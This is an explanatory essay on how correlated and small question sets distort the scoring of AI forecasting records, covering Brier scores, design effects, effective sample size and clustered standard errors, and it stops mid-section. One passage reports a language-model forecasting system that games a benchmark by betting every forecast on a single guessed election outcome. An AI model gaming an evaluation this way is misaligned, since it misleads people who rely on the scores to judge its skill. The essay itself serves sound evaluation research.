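# Small and correlated samples in scoring forecasts about AI

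## What an AI forecasting record contains, and why its questions are not independent

Forecasts about AI are probabilities, dates or ranges that people give in answer to questions such as whether a system will pass a certain score on a test by December, how much revenue a laboratory will report, or when a capability will first appear. Once the outcome is public, anyone can compare it with the forecast. A forecaster's record is a set of these comparisons, and people use it to decide whom to trust on questions that are still open. How far they can trust a record depends on both its length and the number of separate events its questions cover.

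Suppose a forecaster faces ten questions, each about a different AI benchmark (a fixed set of test problems on which developers compare their models). Each question is "Will any AI system score above 80% by 31 December?", and the forecaster answers 30% every time. In October one laboratory releases a model that scores above 80% on all ten. If the outcomes were independent and 30% was the right probability for each, ten Yes results would occur about six times in a million, so the record would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. If the release settled all ten questions together, the record contains only one event, which had a 30% chance and happened. The ten scores are the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know what the questions were about to tell the cases apart.

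### From question to score

Metaculus, an online platform with thousands of forecasters, takes question proposals from its staff and users, and moderators edit the wording before a question opens. The resolution criteria fix in advance what will count as each outcome. Users answer a binary question with a probability of Yes and a range question with a probability distribution over numbers or dates. They can revise their forecasts until the question closes, and Metaculus combines them into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Other platforms combine forecasts differently, so the crowd forecast depends partly on the platform's method. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a mean of the most recent 40% of current forecasts, which replaced a median in August 2022.

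Administrators then resolve the question. They mark some questions "ambiguous" because nobody can establish what happened, and others "annulled" because the wording did not cover what happened. Metaculus does not score these questions, so they drop out of the record.

A forecaster's score on a question can also depend on which moments are scored. Metaculus averages scores over time, so a forecast counts in proportion to how long it stood (Metaculus, *Scores FAQ*). In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) instead used the platform's aggregate forecast at the moment each question closed.

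### Scores, calibration and bias

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, (p − o)², where o is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is Yes and 0.64 if it is No. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, while random probabilities average 0.33. The best expected score depends on the question, because a forecaster who knows the exact probability p still expects a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance. The 0.207 that Metaculus reported for its community prediction on 64 resolved AI questions is therefore hard to judge without knowing roughly how difficult the questions were.

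For forecasts of a number or date, the counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome at or below x, with the question's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Then

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx,

where the second term is 1 once x has reached the outcome o and 0 before that. A forecaster who puts all the probability on 0.6 when the outcome is 0.5 scores 0.1. One who spreads it evenly over the range scores about 0.083 on that outcome, slightly better, because the even spread made no false claim to precision. The integral is the average of the Brier scores for every possible question of the form "Will the outcome be at or below x?", which is why Metaculus treats the two scores as roughly comparable.

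Calibration means that events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. If twenty events are each forecast at 70%, about fourteen should occur. Calibration is a property of a group of forecasts and is a poor measure of how informative they are. Someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen.

Bias is error in one direction. If a forecaster averages 40% on ten milestones and seven of them arrive, the forecasts were on average 30 points too low and leaned towards slow progress. Forecasts can also be poorly calibrated without being biased overall. If a forecaster gives 90% to ten events, of which seven happen, and 10% to ten others, of which three happen, the average forecast of 50% matches the share of events that occurred, but the individual probabilities are far too extreme. Measuring bias also requires deciding, for each question, which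 direction counts as faster progress. Prieto had to reverse the scale on benchmarks of perplexity (a measure of a language model's prediction error), where a lower number means faster progress.

### The standard error

An average score over 25 questions would have been different with another 25. The standard error estimates how much the average varies from one such set to another. It is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of their number. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.04 for 25 questions and 0.02 for 100. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors on either side of the average. For an average Brier score of 0.20, that interval is 0.12 to 0.28 with 25 questions and 0.16 to 0.24 with 100. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, which is inside the first interval but outside the second, so 25 questions are too few to show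 that this forecaster does better than a constant 50%.

The square root arises because good luck on one question tends to offset bad luck on another when scores are independent. The sum of n independent scores, each with variance σ², has variance nσ², so their average has variance σ²/n and standard error σ/√n. If the scores are not independent, the variance of the sum also includes a covariance for every ordered pair of questions. Ten questions have ten variances but ninety of these covariances, so even a weak positive correlation between every pair can add more to the total than the variances do. With an equal correlation ρ between all pairs, n questions are only as informative as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies this formula to repeated samples from AI models.

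### How AI questions come to depend on one another

Forecasting questions are most clearly related when a platform repeats one. The prediction market Polymarket asked which company would have the best AI model, according to a public leaderboard, at the end of November 2025 and again at the end of January 2026. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November* and Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* reproduce the two sets of markets. A leader in November has a good chance of still leading two months later, so the second result adds less information than the first. Repetition also makes a question easier because, as Metaculus notes, forecasters can copy what others said the first time.

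Questions written from the same template also repeat each other, though less closely. The bibliometric questions in Prieto's tournament all asked how many papers in some subfield of machine learning would appear on the arXiv preprint server before some date. Prieto suspects that over periods of about six months, the counts may depend more on the conference calendar than on any underlying growth. If so, a forecaster who misjudges the calendar's effect will make errors on several subfields at once.

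A forecasting tournament can turn one quantity into several questions by asking whether it will pass different thresholds. For its tournament of AI forecasting bots, Metaculus replaced "What will US GDP be?" with questions such as whether it would exceed 2% and whether it would exceed 4%. Benchmark scores can be split the same way. Suppose the best score on a benchmark has a 0.6 chance of passing 40% and a 0.4 chance of passing 50%. Any score that passes 50% also passes 40%, and the correlation between the two outcomes is two-thirds. The CRPS avoids this problem within a single question because it averages over all the thresholds and counts the result once.

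Outcomes of mutually exclusive options are negatively correlated. The January set on Polymarket held 25 separate markets, one for each company, and only one of them could resolve Yes. With equally likely companies, the correlation between any two outcomes would be −1/24. A forecaster who knows nothing and gives each company 4% gets an average Brier score of 0.038. This is misleadingly low compared with the 0.25 earned by answering 50% on every market, because it reflects only the 24 guaranteed No results. A forecaster who gives 90% to the wrong company scores badly on both that company and the actual winner, so negatively correlated outcomes can still produce errors that occur together. Metaculus scores each option in a group as a normal independent question, even where only one can come true.

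The example of the ten benchmarks has a close real counterpart. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. While it was running, OpenAI announced o3, one of the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the scores for the survey's five benchmarks:

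| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | no new figure | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | no new figure | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

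OpenAI's o3 announcement sharply raised the top scores on two of the five benchmarks within weeks. The size of each jump depends on whose figure is used. The 24% on FrontierMath was OpenAI's figure, while Epoch AI's best measurement of o3 was about 18.7%. AI Digest rejected the 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it was a best-of-five result, and put the best valid score that December at 62%.

The forecasters moved together as well. On FrontierMath, the median forecast before the December announcement was about 30 points below the eventual result, and o3 had already passed that forecast by the end of 2024. The median afterwards was about 10 points too high. Whether this crowd was too cautious or too bold on FrontierMath thus depends on whether its members answered before or after the announcement.

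Epoch AI suggests that results on the five benchmarks are correlated because they may all capture one underlying "capability" factor. This is plausible, but a forecasting record is affected only by the correlation between forecast errors, which can be much weaker than the correlation between benchmark scores. If forecasters expect a general rise, their forecasts already include it, and only the unexpected part makes their errors correlated. In the survey, the median forecast was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench, so the five errors were not all in the same direction.

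Questions with overlapping time windows are not independent, even when their deadlines differ. AI Digest asked for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025. A market copied in Struct's *Will Google Gemini score at least 40% on the FrontierMath Benchmark* had a deadline of 30 June 2026. As the two questions were worded, a high score by a Gemini model in late 2025 would have counted towards both.

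Deadlines also affect which questions have resolved and entered the record. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions of the form "Will X occur before 2034?", each with a 20% chance of Yes spread evenly over ten years. After one year about two have resolved, both as Yes, because a question can resolve No only at the deadline. A forecaster who said 50% throughout then has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who gave the correct 20% has 0.64. After ten years the expected scores are 0.25 and 0.16. Any AI record that includes questions resolved ahead of schedule will make people who expect things to happen look more accurate than they are, especially in its early years.

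Finally, a common cause can affect questions that seem unrelated. Prieto points out that most of the tournament's forecasts came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a period he thought qualitatively different from the one that followed. Events outside AI can also affect several questions at once. Prieto attributes the tournament's largest misses on computing power to a spike in the price of graphics processors, probably caused by pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners. A change in the ratings used to resolve questions can have the same effect. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework for rating the risks of its models, and four questions in the AI Digest survey relied on the old ratings. Two had already resolved Yes. The question on persuasion was never resolved because the new framework dropped that category. AI Digest expected the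 question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to go unresolved too, though Epoch AI later listed it as a Yes.

### Too few questions, or the same question many times

People often complain that AI forecasting records are short and that their questions repeat the same information, without separating the two problems. These problems call for different remedies, and the second is harder to spot.

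If the scores on twelve independent questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 0.058. That is wide but accurate, and more questions of the same sort will narrow it. If a single model release settles 120 questions, all with the same forecast and the same outcome, their scores are identical and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. The true uncertainty is still that of a single question, which is 0.2 if scores vary from one event to the next as much as they did among the twelve. Adding another hundred benchmarks that the same release will settle does not reduce it. Only questions about other developments or other years will. The repetition does not bias the average score, but it makes the calculated standard error too small.

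Most real sets lie between these extremes. Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with Clade I mpox, one branch of the mpox virus, before the start of 2025. If the outcomes had been perfectly correlated, the 15 questions would have provided only as much information as one. Because countries differ, they provided more than that, but less than 15 independent questions would have. Metaculus also expects that adjusting for such correlations will matter little once a set is large. That holds if the extra questions cover new events, but a tournament on a single topic has highly correlated questions by design, as Metaculus says of tournaments on AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions in the tournament that Prieto studied had resolved unambiguously. That is a respectable number, but most of the forecasts had come due in the same period of AI history.

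## How many independent questions a correlated set is worth

The Metaculus record contains 64 resolved AI questions. Depending on how strongly their scores are correlated, an average over them can be nearly as precise as an average over 64 independent questions, or no more precise than an average over three or four. A short calculation converts the strength of the correlation into an equivalent number of independent questions.

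### The variance of an average

Suppose the scores on n questions each have variance σ², and every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ. The covariance of each pair is then ρσ². Adding the n variances to the covariances of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives

Var(sum) = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ².

The average is the sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

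Independent scores would give σ²/n. Statisticians call the bracket the design effect, because it is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions whose average would have the same variance. Setting σ²/n_eff equal to the expression above gives

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For 64 questions with ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15 and the effective sample size is about 15. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 7.3 and the 64 questions are worth about 9 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so it roughly doubles at ρ = 0.05 and is 2.7 times as large at ρ = 0.1.

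Correlations as small as 0.05 and 0.1 are easier to judge when converted to probabilities. If two events each have probability p and their outcomes have correlation ρ, the chance that both happen is p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the probability of the second event once the first has happened, p + ρ(1 − p). If two benchmarks each have a 30% chance of being passed this year, news that a model has passed one raises the probability for the other to 33.5% with ρ = 0.05, 37% with ρ = 0.1, and 51% with ρ = 0.3. Many people would raise their forecast for the second benchmark by at least 7 points on such news, which implies a correlation of at least 0.1. If every pair among the 64 questions had a correlation of 0.1, and the forecaster had answered 30% to each, the record would be worth about nine independent questions.

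### The ceiling

The variance formula can also take the form

Var(average) = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

When ρ is positive, each score behaves like the sum of a part that all the questions share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over more questions shrinks the second part towards zero but doesn't reduce the first. However many questions there are, the variance of the average stays above ρσ² and the effective sample size stays below 1/ρ. This limit is 20 for ρ = 0.05 and 10 for ρ = 0.1. Doubling the set from 64 questions to 128 raises the effective sample size only from 15.4 to 17.4 for ρ = 0.05, and from 8.8 to 9.3 for ρ = 0.1.

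*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which concerns human ratings of AI models, turns the formula round to find how many correlated observations match n₀ independent ones:

n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ).

With ρ = 0.05, it takes 19 questions to reach an effective sample size of 10, 57 to reach 15 and 361 to reach 19. No number of questions is enough to reach 20. The same kind of limit applies to state results within one US presidential election, for which *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) uses the same variance formula.

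### Questions in clusters

The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term "design effect", which comes from household surveys, in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, Groves and Krotki, 1975) defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. Survey organisations save travel by interviewing several people in each of a limited number of villages, but neighbours tend to resemble one another. In one of the 1975 paper's examples, clusters of 50 people with a correlation of 0.10 produce a design effect of 5.9, so a thousand such interviews are worth about 170 independent ones.

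For AI forecasts, a cluster might hold all the questions that depend on one model release, or all those about one company's revenue. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, state the assumptions under which Kish's formula holds. Every observation has variance σ², two observations in the same cluster have covariance ρσ², and two in different clusters have covariance zero. With G clusters of m questions, each cluster contributes m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and the derivation above gives

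Var(average) = (σ²/Gm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

When questions are correlated only within clusters of equal size, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If 64 questions form 8 clusters of 8 with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.1 and the effective sample size is about 21. If all 64 questions were correlated with each other at the same ρ, the effective sample size would be about 3.

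Adding questions in a new cluster raises the effective sample size more than adding the same number to existing clusters. Eight more questions raise it from 20.6 to 23.2 if they form a ninth cluster, but only to 21.2 if one is added to each existing cluster. With G clusters, the effective sample size cannot exceed G/ρ, which is about 27 for eight clusters with ρ = 0.3. Even if the questions within each cluster were perfectly correlated, eight clusters would still provide eight independent observations.

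That calculation depends heavily on assuming zero covariance between clusters. Questions in different clusters might instead have a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because a general speed-up in AI progress affects them all. Each question has 7 partners in its own cluster and 56 outside it, so the design effect would be 1 + 7 × 0.3 + 56 × 0.05 = 5.9, and the effective sample size would fall from 21 to 11. The weak correlation adds more to the design effect than the strong one (2.8 compared with 2.1) because it applies to eight times as many pairs.

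*ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI systems' forecasts on general topics, treats all its questions as independent when it tests whether one system is better than another. It acknowledges in its statistical appendix that correlation within topics could make those tests overconfident, but argues that the variety of its domains and sources makes a meaningful change in the results unlikely. This argument is reasonable for a set of questions on many subjects but much weaker for a set confined to AI.

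Clusters of unequal size reduce the effective sample size further. If every question has the same weight, the derivation by Gabler and colleagues replaces m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of questions, which is larger than the plain average whenever the sizes differ. If one cluster holds 36 of the 64 questions and seven others hold 4 each, the average size is still 8, but m becomes (36² + 7 × 4²)/64 = 22. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 7.3, so the 64 questions are worth about 9 independent ones instead of 21. The large cluster also has more than half of the weight in the average score. For this reason, *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) suggests that it may be better to give each block of related events the same weight.

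### Using the effective sample size in a probability calculation

The effective sample size reproduces the variance of an average but not the whole distribution of outcomes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), on tests that try to provoke harmful responses from AI models, warns that using the effective sample size in a binomial formula gives only a first approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. This model draws a shared probability from a beta distribution and treats the outcomes as independent given that probability.

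In the earlier example of ten benchmarks, each with a 30% chance of a Yes, a correlation of ρ = 0.3 gives an effective sample size of 2.7. Raising the 30% chance to the power 2.7 gives a probability of about 3.9% that all ten resolve Yes, while the beta-binomial model with the same average and correlation gives 1.8%. Both are thousands of times larger than the six in a million for independent outcomes, so using the effective sample size corrects most of the error from assuming independence. The remaining error can still move a result across a conventional 5% or 1% threshold.

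### One correlation, three different effects

Kish and colleagues stress that each quantity analysts calculate from a survey has its own design effect. Likewise, correlated outcomes in a forecasting record can make a test of bias far less precise, barely affect the precision of an average Brier score, and make a comparison between two forecasters either far less precise or more precise.

Let Yᵢ be 1 if question i resolves Yes and 0 if it resolves No, and let pᵢ be the forecast, fixed before the outcome. Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) is the chance that both questions resolve Yes minus the product of their separate chances, given what people could know when they made the forecasts. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) takes this covariance to be zero for events in the same period, since it treats them as independent once the history up to the previous period is known. An unexpected model release that settles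 several questions at once violates that assumption. (Dependence between forecasts made one after another raises separate issues, which belong to the testing of calibration.)

Two questions are enough to show the three effects. Each has a 50% chance of resolving Yes, and one release will settle both the same way. Each outcome has variance 0.25, and their covariance is also 0.25. A forecaster puts the chance of Yes at 30% for the first question and 70% for the second.

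**Bias.** The error on a question is Yᵢ − pᵢ, and the measure of bias is the average error. The forecasts are constants, and subtracting a constant does not change a covariance:

Cov(Yᵢ − pᵢ, Yⱼ − pⱼ) = Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ).

If two questions always resolve the same way, with a 50% chance of Yes, a forecaster who gives 30% on one and 70% on the other has the right average forecast. But after two Yeses the errors (outcome minus forecast) are +0.7 and +0.3, averaging +0.5, and the forecasts look far too low. After two Noes the errors are −0.3 and −0.7, averaging −0.5, and the forecasts look far too high. The standard deviation of the average error is 0.5, the same as for one question, and no choice of forecasts can reduce it. For two independent questions with the same chance of Yes, it would be 0.35.

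**Brier scores.** Since Yᵢ is either 0 or 1, Yᵢ² equals Yᵢ, and the Brier score becomes

(pᵢ − Yᵢ)² = pᵢ² − 2pᵢYᵢ + Yᵢ = pᵢ² + (1 − 2pᵢ)Yᵢ.

The first term is a constant. The outcome enters only through the second, so

Cov(Bᵢ, Bⱼ) = (1 − 2pᵢ)(1 − 2pⱼ) Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ),

where B stands for the Brier score. The factor 1 − 2p is positive for forecasts below 50%, negative for forecasts above 50% and zero at 50%. For forecasts of 30% and 70% the product is 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.16, and the covariance is −0.04. Two Yeses give scores of 0.49 and 0.09, while two Noes give 0.09 and 0.49. The average is 0.29 either way. Had the forecaster said 30% to both questions, the covariance would have been +0.04, and the average would have been 0.49 or 0.09 depending on a single event.

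**Score differences.** Let a second forecaster give probabilities qᵢ. The difference between the two Brier scores on a question is

Dᵢ = (pᵢ − Yᵢ)² − (qᵢ − Yᵢ)² = pᵢ² − qᵢ² − 2(pᵢ − qᵢ)Yᵢ.

Again only the last term depends on the outcome, and multiplying the two coefficients gives

Cov(Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = 4(pᵢ − qᵢ)(pⱼ − qⱼ) Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ).

The sign of the covariance now depends on whether the first forecaster differs from the second in the same direction on both questions. Against a rival who says 20% and 60%, the first forecaster is 10 points higher on both, and the covariance is 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = +0.01. The first forecaster wins by an average of 0.11 per question after two Yeses and loses by an average of 0.09 after two Noes. Against a rival who says 20% and 80%, the first forecaster is 10 points higher on one question and 10 points lower on the other. The covariance is −0.01, and the first forecaster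 wins by an average of 0.05 per question after either two Yeses or two Noes.

| Average over the two questions | After two Yeses | After two Noes | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, forecasts of 30% and 70% | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Brier score, forecasts of 30% and 70% | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Brier score, forecasts of 30% and 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | +0.04 |
| Score difference between 30%, 70% and 20%, 60% | −0.11 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
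| Score difference between 30%, 70% and 20%, 80% | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A negative score difference favours the first forecaster.

### What this does to a set of 64 questions

All three quantities have the form of a constant plus aᵢYᵢ. The coefficient aᵢ is 1 for an error, 1 − 2pᵢ for a Brier score and −2(pᵢ − qᵢ) for a score difference. If the outcomes all have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the design effect is

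1 + ρ × [(Σaᵢ)²/Σaᵢ² − 1].

When all the coefficients are equal, the ratio in the bracket is n and the design effect is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. When they add up to zero, the design effect is 1 − ρ, so the set is slightly more informative than an independent one.

For a test of bias, 64 questions with an outcome correlation of 0.1 are worth about 9 independent questions, whatever the forecasts were. For an average Brier score, the effective sample size also depends on the forecasts. It is about 9 if the forecaster said 30% to every question. If the forecaster said 30% to 48 of them and 70% to the other 16, the design effect falls to 2.5 and the effective sample size rises to about 26. With 32 questions at each forecast, the effective sample size is about 71.

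The coefficients for a score difference work the same way. If one forecaster is 10 points above the other on all 64 questions, the comparison is worth about 9 independent questions. If that forecaster is 10 points above on half of them and 10 points below on the rest, it is worth about 71. The disputes people most want to settle with a forecasting record are of the first kind. Someone who expects fast AI progress and someone who expects slow progress will usually disagree in the same direction across questions, and a single fast or slow year can decide most of the questions.

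Rewording questions does not make their scores less correlated. A forecaster who gives 30% to "Will a model pass this benchmark?" and 70% to "Will every model fail it?" has forecasts on both sides of 50%, but the two outcomes are now negatively correlated. Each of these reverses the sign of the correlation between the scores, so together they leave it unchanged. Before checking a record for real cancellation, an analyst should restate every question so that Yes means faster progress.

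Mutually exclusive options are a special case. In the Polymarket set of 25 companies, exactly one market can resolve Yes, so the average outcome is always 0.04. Any forecaster whose 25 probabilities add up to 100% therefore has an average error of zero. This average has zero variance, which makes the effective sample size infinite. The large sample size is not useful here, because the average doesn't measure whether the forecaster favoured the right companies.

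Forecasters can also exploit questions that depend on the same outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of questions about US politics in 2025, answered in 2023 when the presidential election looks like a coin flip. A forecasting system can pick a winner and make every other forecast as if that guess were correct, which will work extremely well half the time. In a simplified version, 64 questions all resolve Yes if one candidate wins and No otherwise. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and scores 0.25. A gambler says 90% throughout and scores 0.01 or 0.81, an average of 0.41 across the two outcomes. The gambler's average is worse, but the gambler still finishes ahead half the time. On 64 independent coin flips, the same strategy would finish ahead about once in a thousand attempts. The paper is about forecasts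 by AI systems, but the arithmetic is the same for people, including those who simply have a strong view about the direction of AI.

### Why nobody can read ρ off a short record

Every effective sample size above assumes a value of ρ. An analyst cannot estimate ρ from the record itself when there is only one shared shock. The shock shifts all the scores by the same amount, so it changes their average but not the scatter around it. The observed variance of the scores is therefore σ²(1 − ρ) on average, which is smaller than the true σ². For 64 questions with ρ = 0.3, the usual standard error is then too small by a factor of more than five. The analyst also cannot separate the forecaster's skill from the effect of the shock.

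A second shock lets the analyst estimate the variance between clusters, but the estimate is hardly useful because it rests on a single difference between two cluster averages. If cluster averages follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for their variance runs from about a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times the estimate. With eight clusters, the interval runs from 0.4 to 4 times the estimate, and with forty, from about 0.7 to 1.6 times.

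Medical researchers face this problem when they assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation*, use an approximate formula by Swiger for the variance of an estimated ρ. With G clusters of m observations and N = Gm in total, it is

Var(estimated ρ) = 2(N − 1)(1 − ρ)²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]² / [m²(N − G)(G − 1)].

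The factor G − 1 makes the variance infinite for a single cluster. For eight clusters of eight questions and an estimated correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.15. A rough 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.6, which corresponds to effective sample sizes from 64 down to 12. More questions about the same eight developments help only a little, since the standard error stays above 0.11 however many there are.

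Tishkovskaya and colleagues had a pilot study of 413 patients in 12 clusters for the trial they were planning, but they judged its estimate of ρ too imprecise to use alone. For one outcome, the estimate was 0.00. Swiger's formula gives it a standard error of about 0.013, so a true value of 0.025 would not have been surprising. With 34 patients per cluster, a ρ of 0.025 gives a design effect of about 1.8, which means a trial would need almost twice as many patients as it would if ρ were zero.

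*Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes* cites the statisticians Donner and Klar, who advise against putting too much trust in an estimate from fewer than about 40 clusters. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* recommends publishing a confidence interval with every estimate. A record of AI forecasts that covers a few years may contain only two or three developments as large as the release of ChatGPT, so it would reach 40 clusters only if a cluster were defined loosely.

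Short records also tend to make ρ look too small. Lenders estimating how strongly defaults on different loans move together often have data on thousands of borrowers but only a few years. *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (2017) reports that common estimates of this correlation are biased downwards, and that the bias depends more on the number of periods than on the number of borrowers. *Modelling Correlations in Portfolio Credit Risk* finds large errors even in a model with only one common factor. Rare shocks can contribute to the problem. If each year has a one-in-five chance of a major shock, a two-year record has a 64% chance of containing none. The questions in a record without a shock will seem nearly independent, so the analyst will overestimate how informative the record is.

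Treating borrowers with different default risks as if they were alike also makes the estimated correlation systematically too low, according to the paper on exposure pools. More years of data would not correct this bias. The same mistake is easy to make with AI question sets, because they mix near-certainties with long shots.

### Borrowing a value, or reporting several

An analyst who cannot estimate ρ from the record might borrow a value from elsewhere. Tishkovskaya and colleagues collected 34 estimates from 16 earlier trials, ranging from 0 to 0.40. Eight members of the trial team rated how relevant each estimate was, and a statistical model combined the estimates into a distribution of plausible values. This gave a sample size of 450 to 480 patients, compared with 500 to 600 under a conventional approach. Researchers who wanted to use this method for AI forecasts would need many earlier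 question sets, each covering several separate shocks, and an argument that the old shocks resembled the new ones.

Kish and colleagues were more hopeful about carrying values of ρ from one survey to another, because ρ, unlike the design effect, does not automatically grow with cluster size. But they found that ρ varied about a hundredfold between variables in a single survey. It was commonly 0.001 to 0.005 for basic facts such as age, and reached 0.1 or 0.2 for some social and economic variables. A correlation taken from questions about elections or exchange rates could be wrong for AI benchmarks by a similar factor.

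*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests of AI models. This method measures how scores vary within and between clusters, so the analyst doesn't have to choose ρ. It still requires enough clusters, and the analyst must decide which questions belong together. If the analyst groups questions after the results are known, the groups can reflect the shock that occurred but miss others that could have occurred.

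For a record with few shocks, the honest course is to calculate the result for several values of ρ. The range should extend well above zero, since guessing too low is the costlier mistake for anyone planning a new set of questions. In medical trials, *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* warns that an underestimate can leave a study severely short of statistical power. For the 64 questions, the effective sample sizes are:

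| ρ | All 64 correlated | 8 independent clusters of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 |

The correlation in this table is between the quantities the analyst averages, so the right row may differ between a claim about bias and a claim about Brier scores. The choice of column can matter as much as the choice of row. Suppose a forecaster's Brier scores on 64 questions have an average of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the questions are independent, the average is 2.8 standard errors below 0.25, the score for a constant forecast of 50%. It is 2.1 standard errors below with eight clusters and ρ = 0.1, and 1.6 with eight clusters and ρ = 0.3. If all 64 questions are correlated at 0.1, it is only 1.0 standard error below, which is little evidence that the forecaster has any skill.

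## Clustered standard errors, bootstraps and question weights

An analyst can avoid assuming a value for ρ by using a clustered standard error or a cluster bootstrap, but both need more clusters than most AI records have. Metaculus instead weights each question by a formula. This works with few clusters, but the result depends on the formula.

### The clustered standard error

Miller gives the formula for tests of AI models, whose questions often come in groups, such as several questions about the same passage of text. For score differences it reads

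SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄).

SE(naive) is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, d_ic is the score difference on question i of cluster c, and d̄ is the average of all n differences. For every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster, the triple sum adds the product of their deviations from d̄. The product is positive when both differences are above the average or both are below it, and this increases the standard error. If the deviations within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result stays close to SE(naive). The formula leaves out pairs from different clusters because it assumes that clusters are independent.

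Suppose two forecasters answer twelve questions about AI, three on each of four subjects. Each difference below is the first forecaster's Brier score minus the second's, so a positive number means the second forecaster did better.

| Subject | Score differences | Total deviation from the average of 0.04 | Sum of cross-products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.10, 0.08, 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.0208 |
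| Coding | 0.06, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Cybersecurity | −0.04, −0.02, −0.06 | −0.24 | 0.0376 |
| Computer use | 0.05, 0.01, 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.0014 |

The standard deviation of the twelve differences is 0.057, which gives a naive standard error of 0.0165. Their average, 0.04, is 2.4 standard errors above zero. If the two forecasters were equally good, an average at least this far from zero would occur about 3% of the time, based on a t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of questions). Most analysts would conclude that the second forecaster is better.

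The cross-products add up to 0.0576. Dividing by 144 and adding the naive variance of 0.00027 gives a clustered standard error of 0.026, so the average is about 1.5 standard errors above zero. With four clusters, the appropriate t distribution has 3 degrees of freedom, and equally good forecasters would produce a result this far from zero about 22% of the time. The three differences within each subject are close together, so the twelve differences amount to little more than four separate results, three of which favour the second forecaster.

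Miller calculated clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three sets of questions. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per reading passage, the clustered standard error was 1.1 times the naive one. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was three times as large.

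### What goes wrong with few clusters

Those sets have at least 250 clusters each, while a record of AI forecasts may have four. The trouble with four is easiest to see in a more compact version of the formula, which Miller gives for score differences. If S_c is the total deviation in cluster c, then

SE(clustered) = (1/n) × √(Σ_c S_c²).

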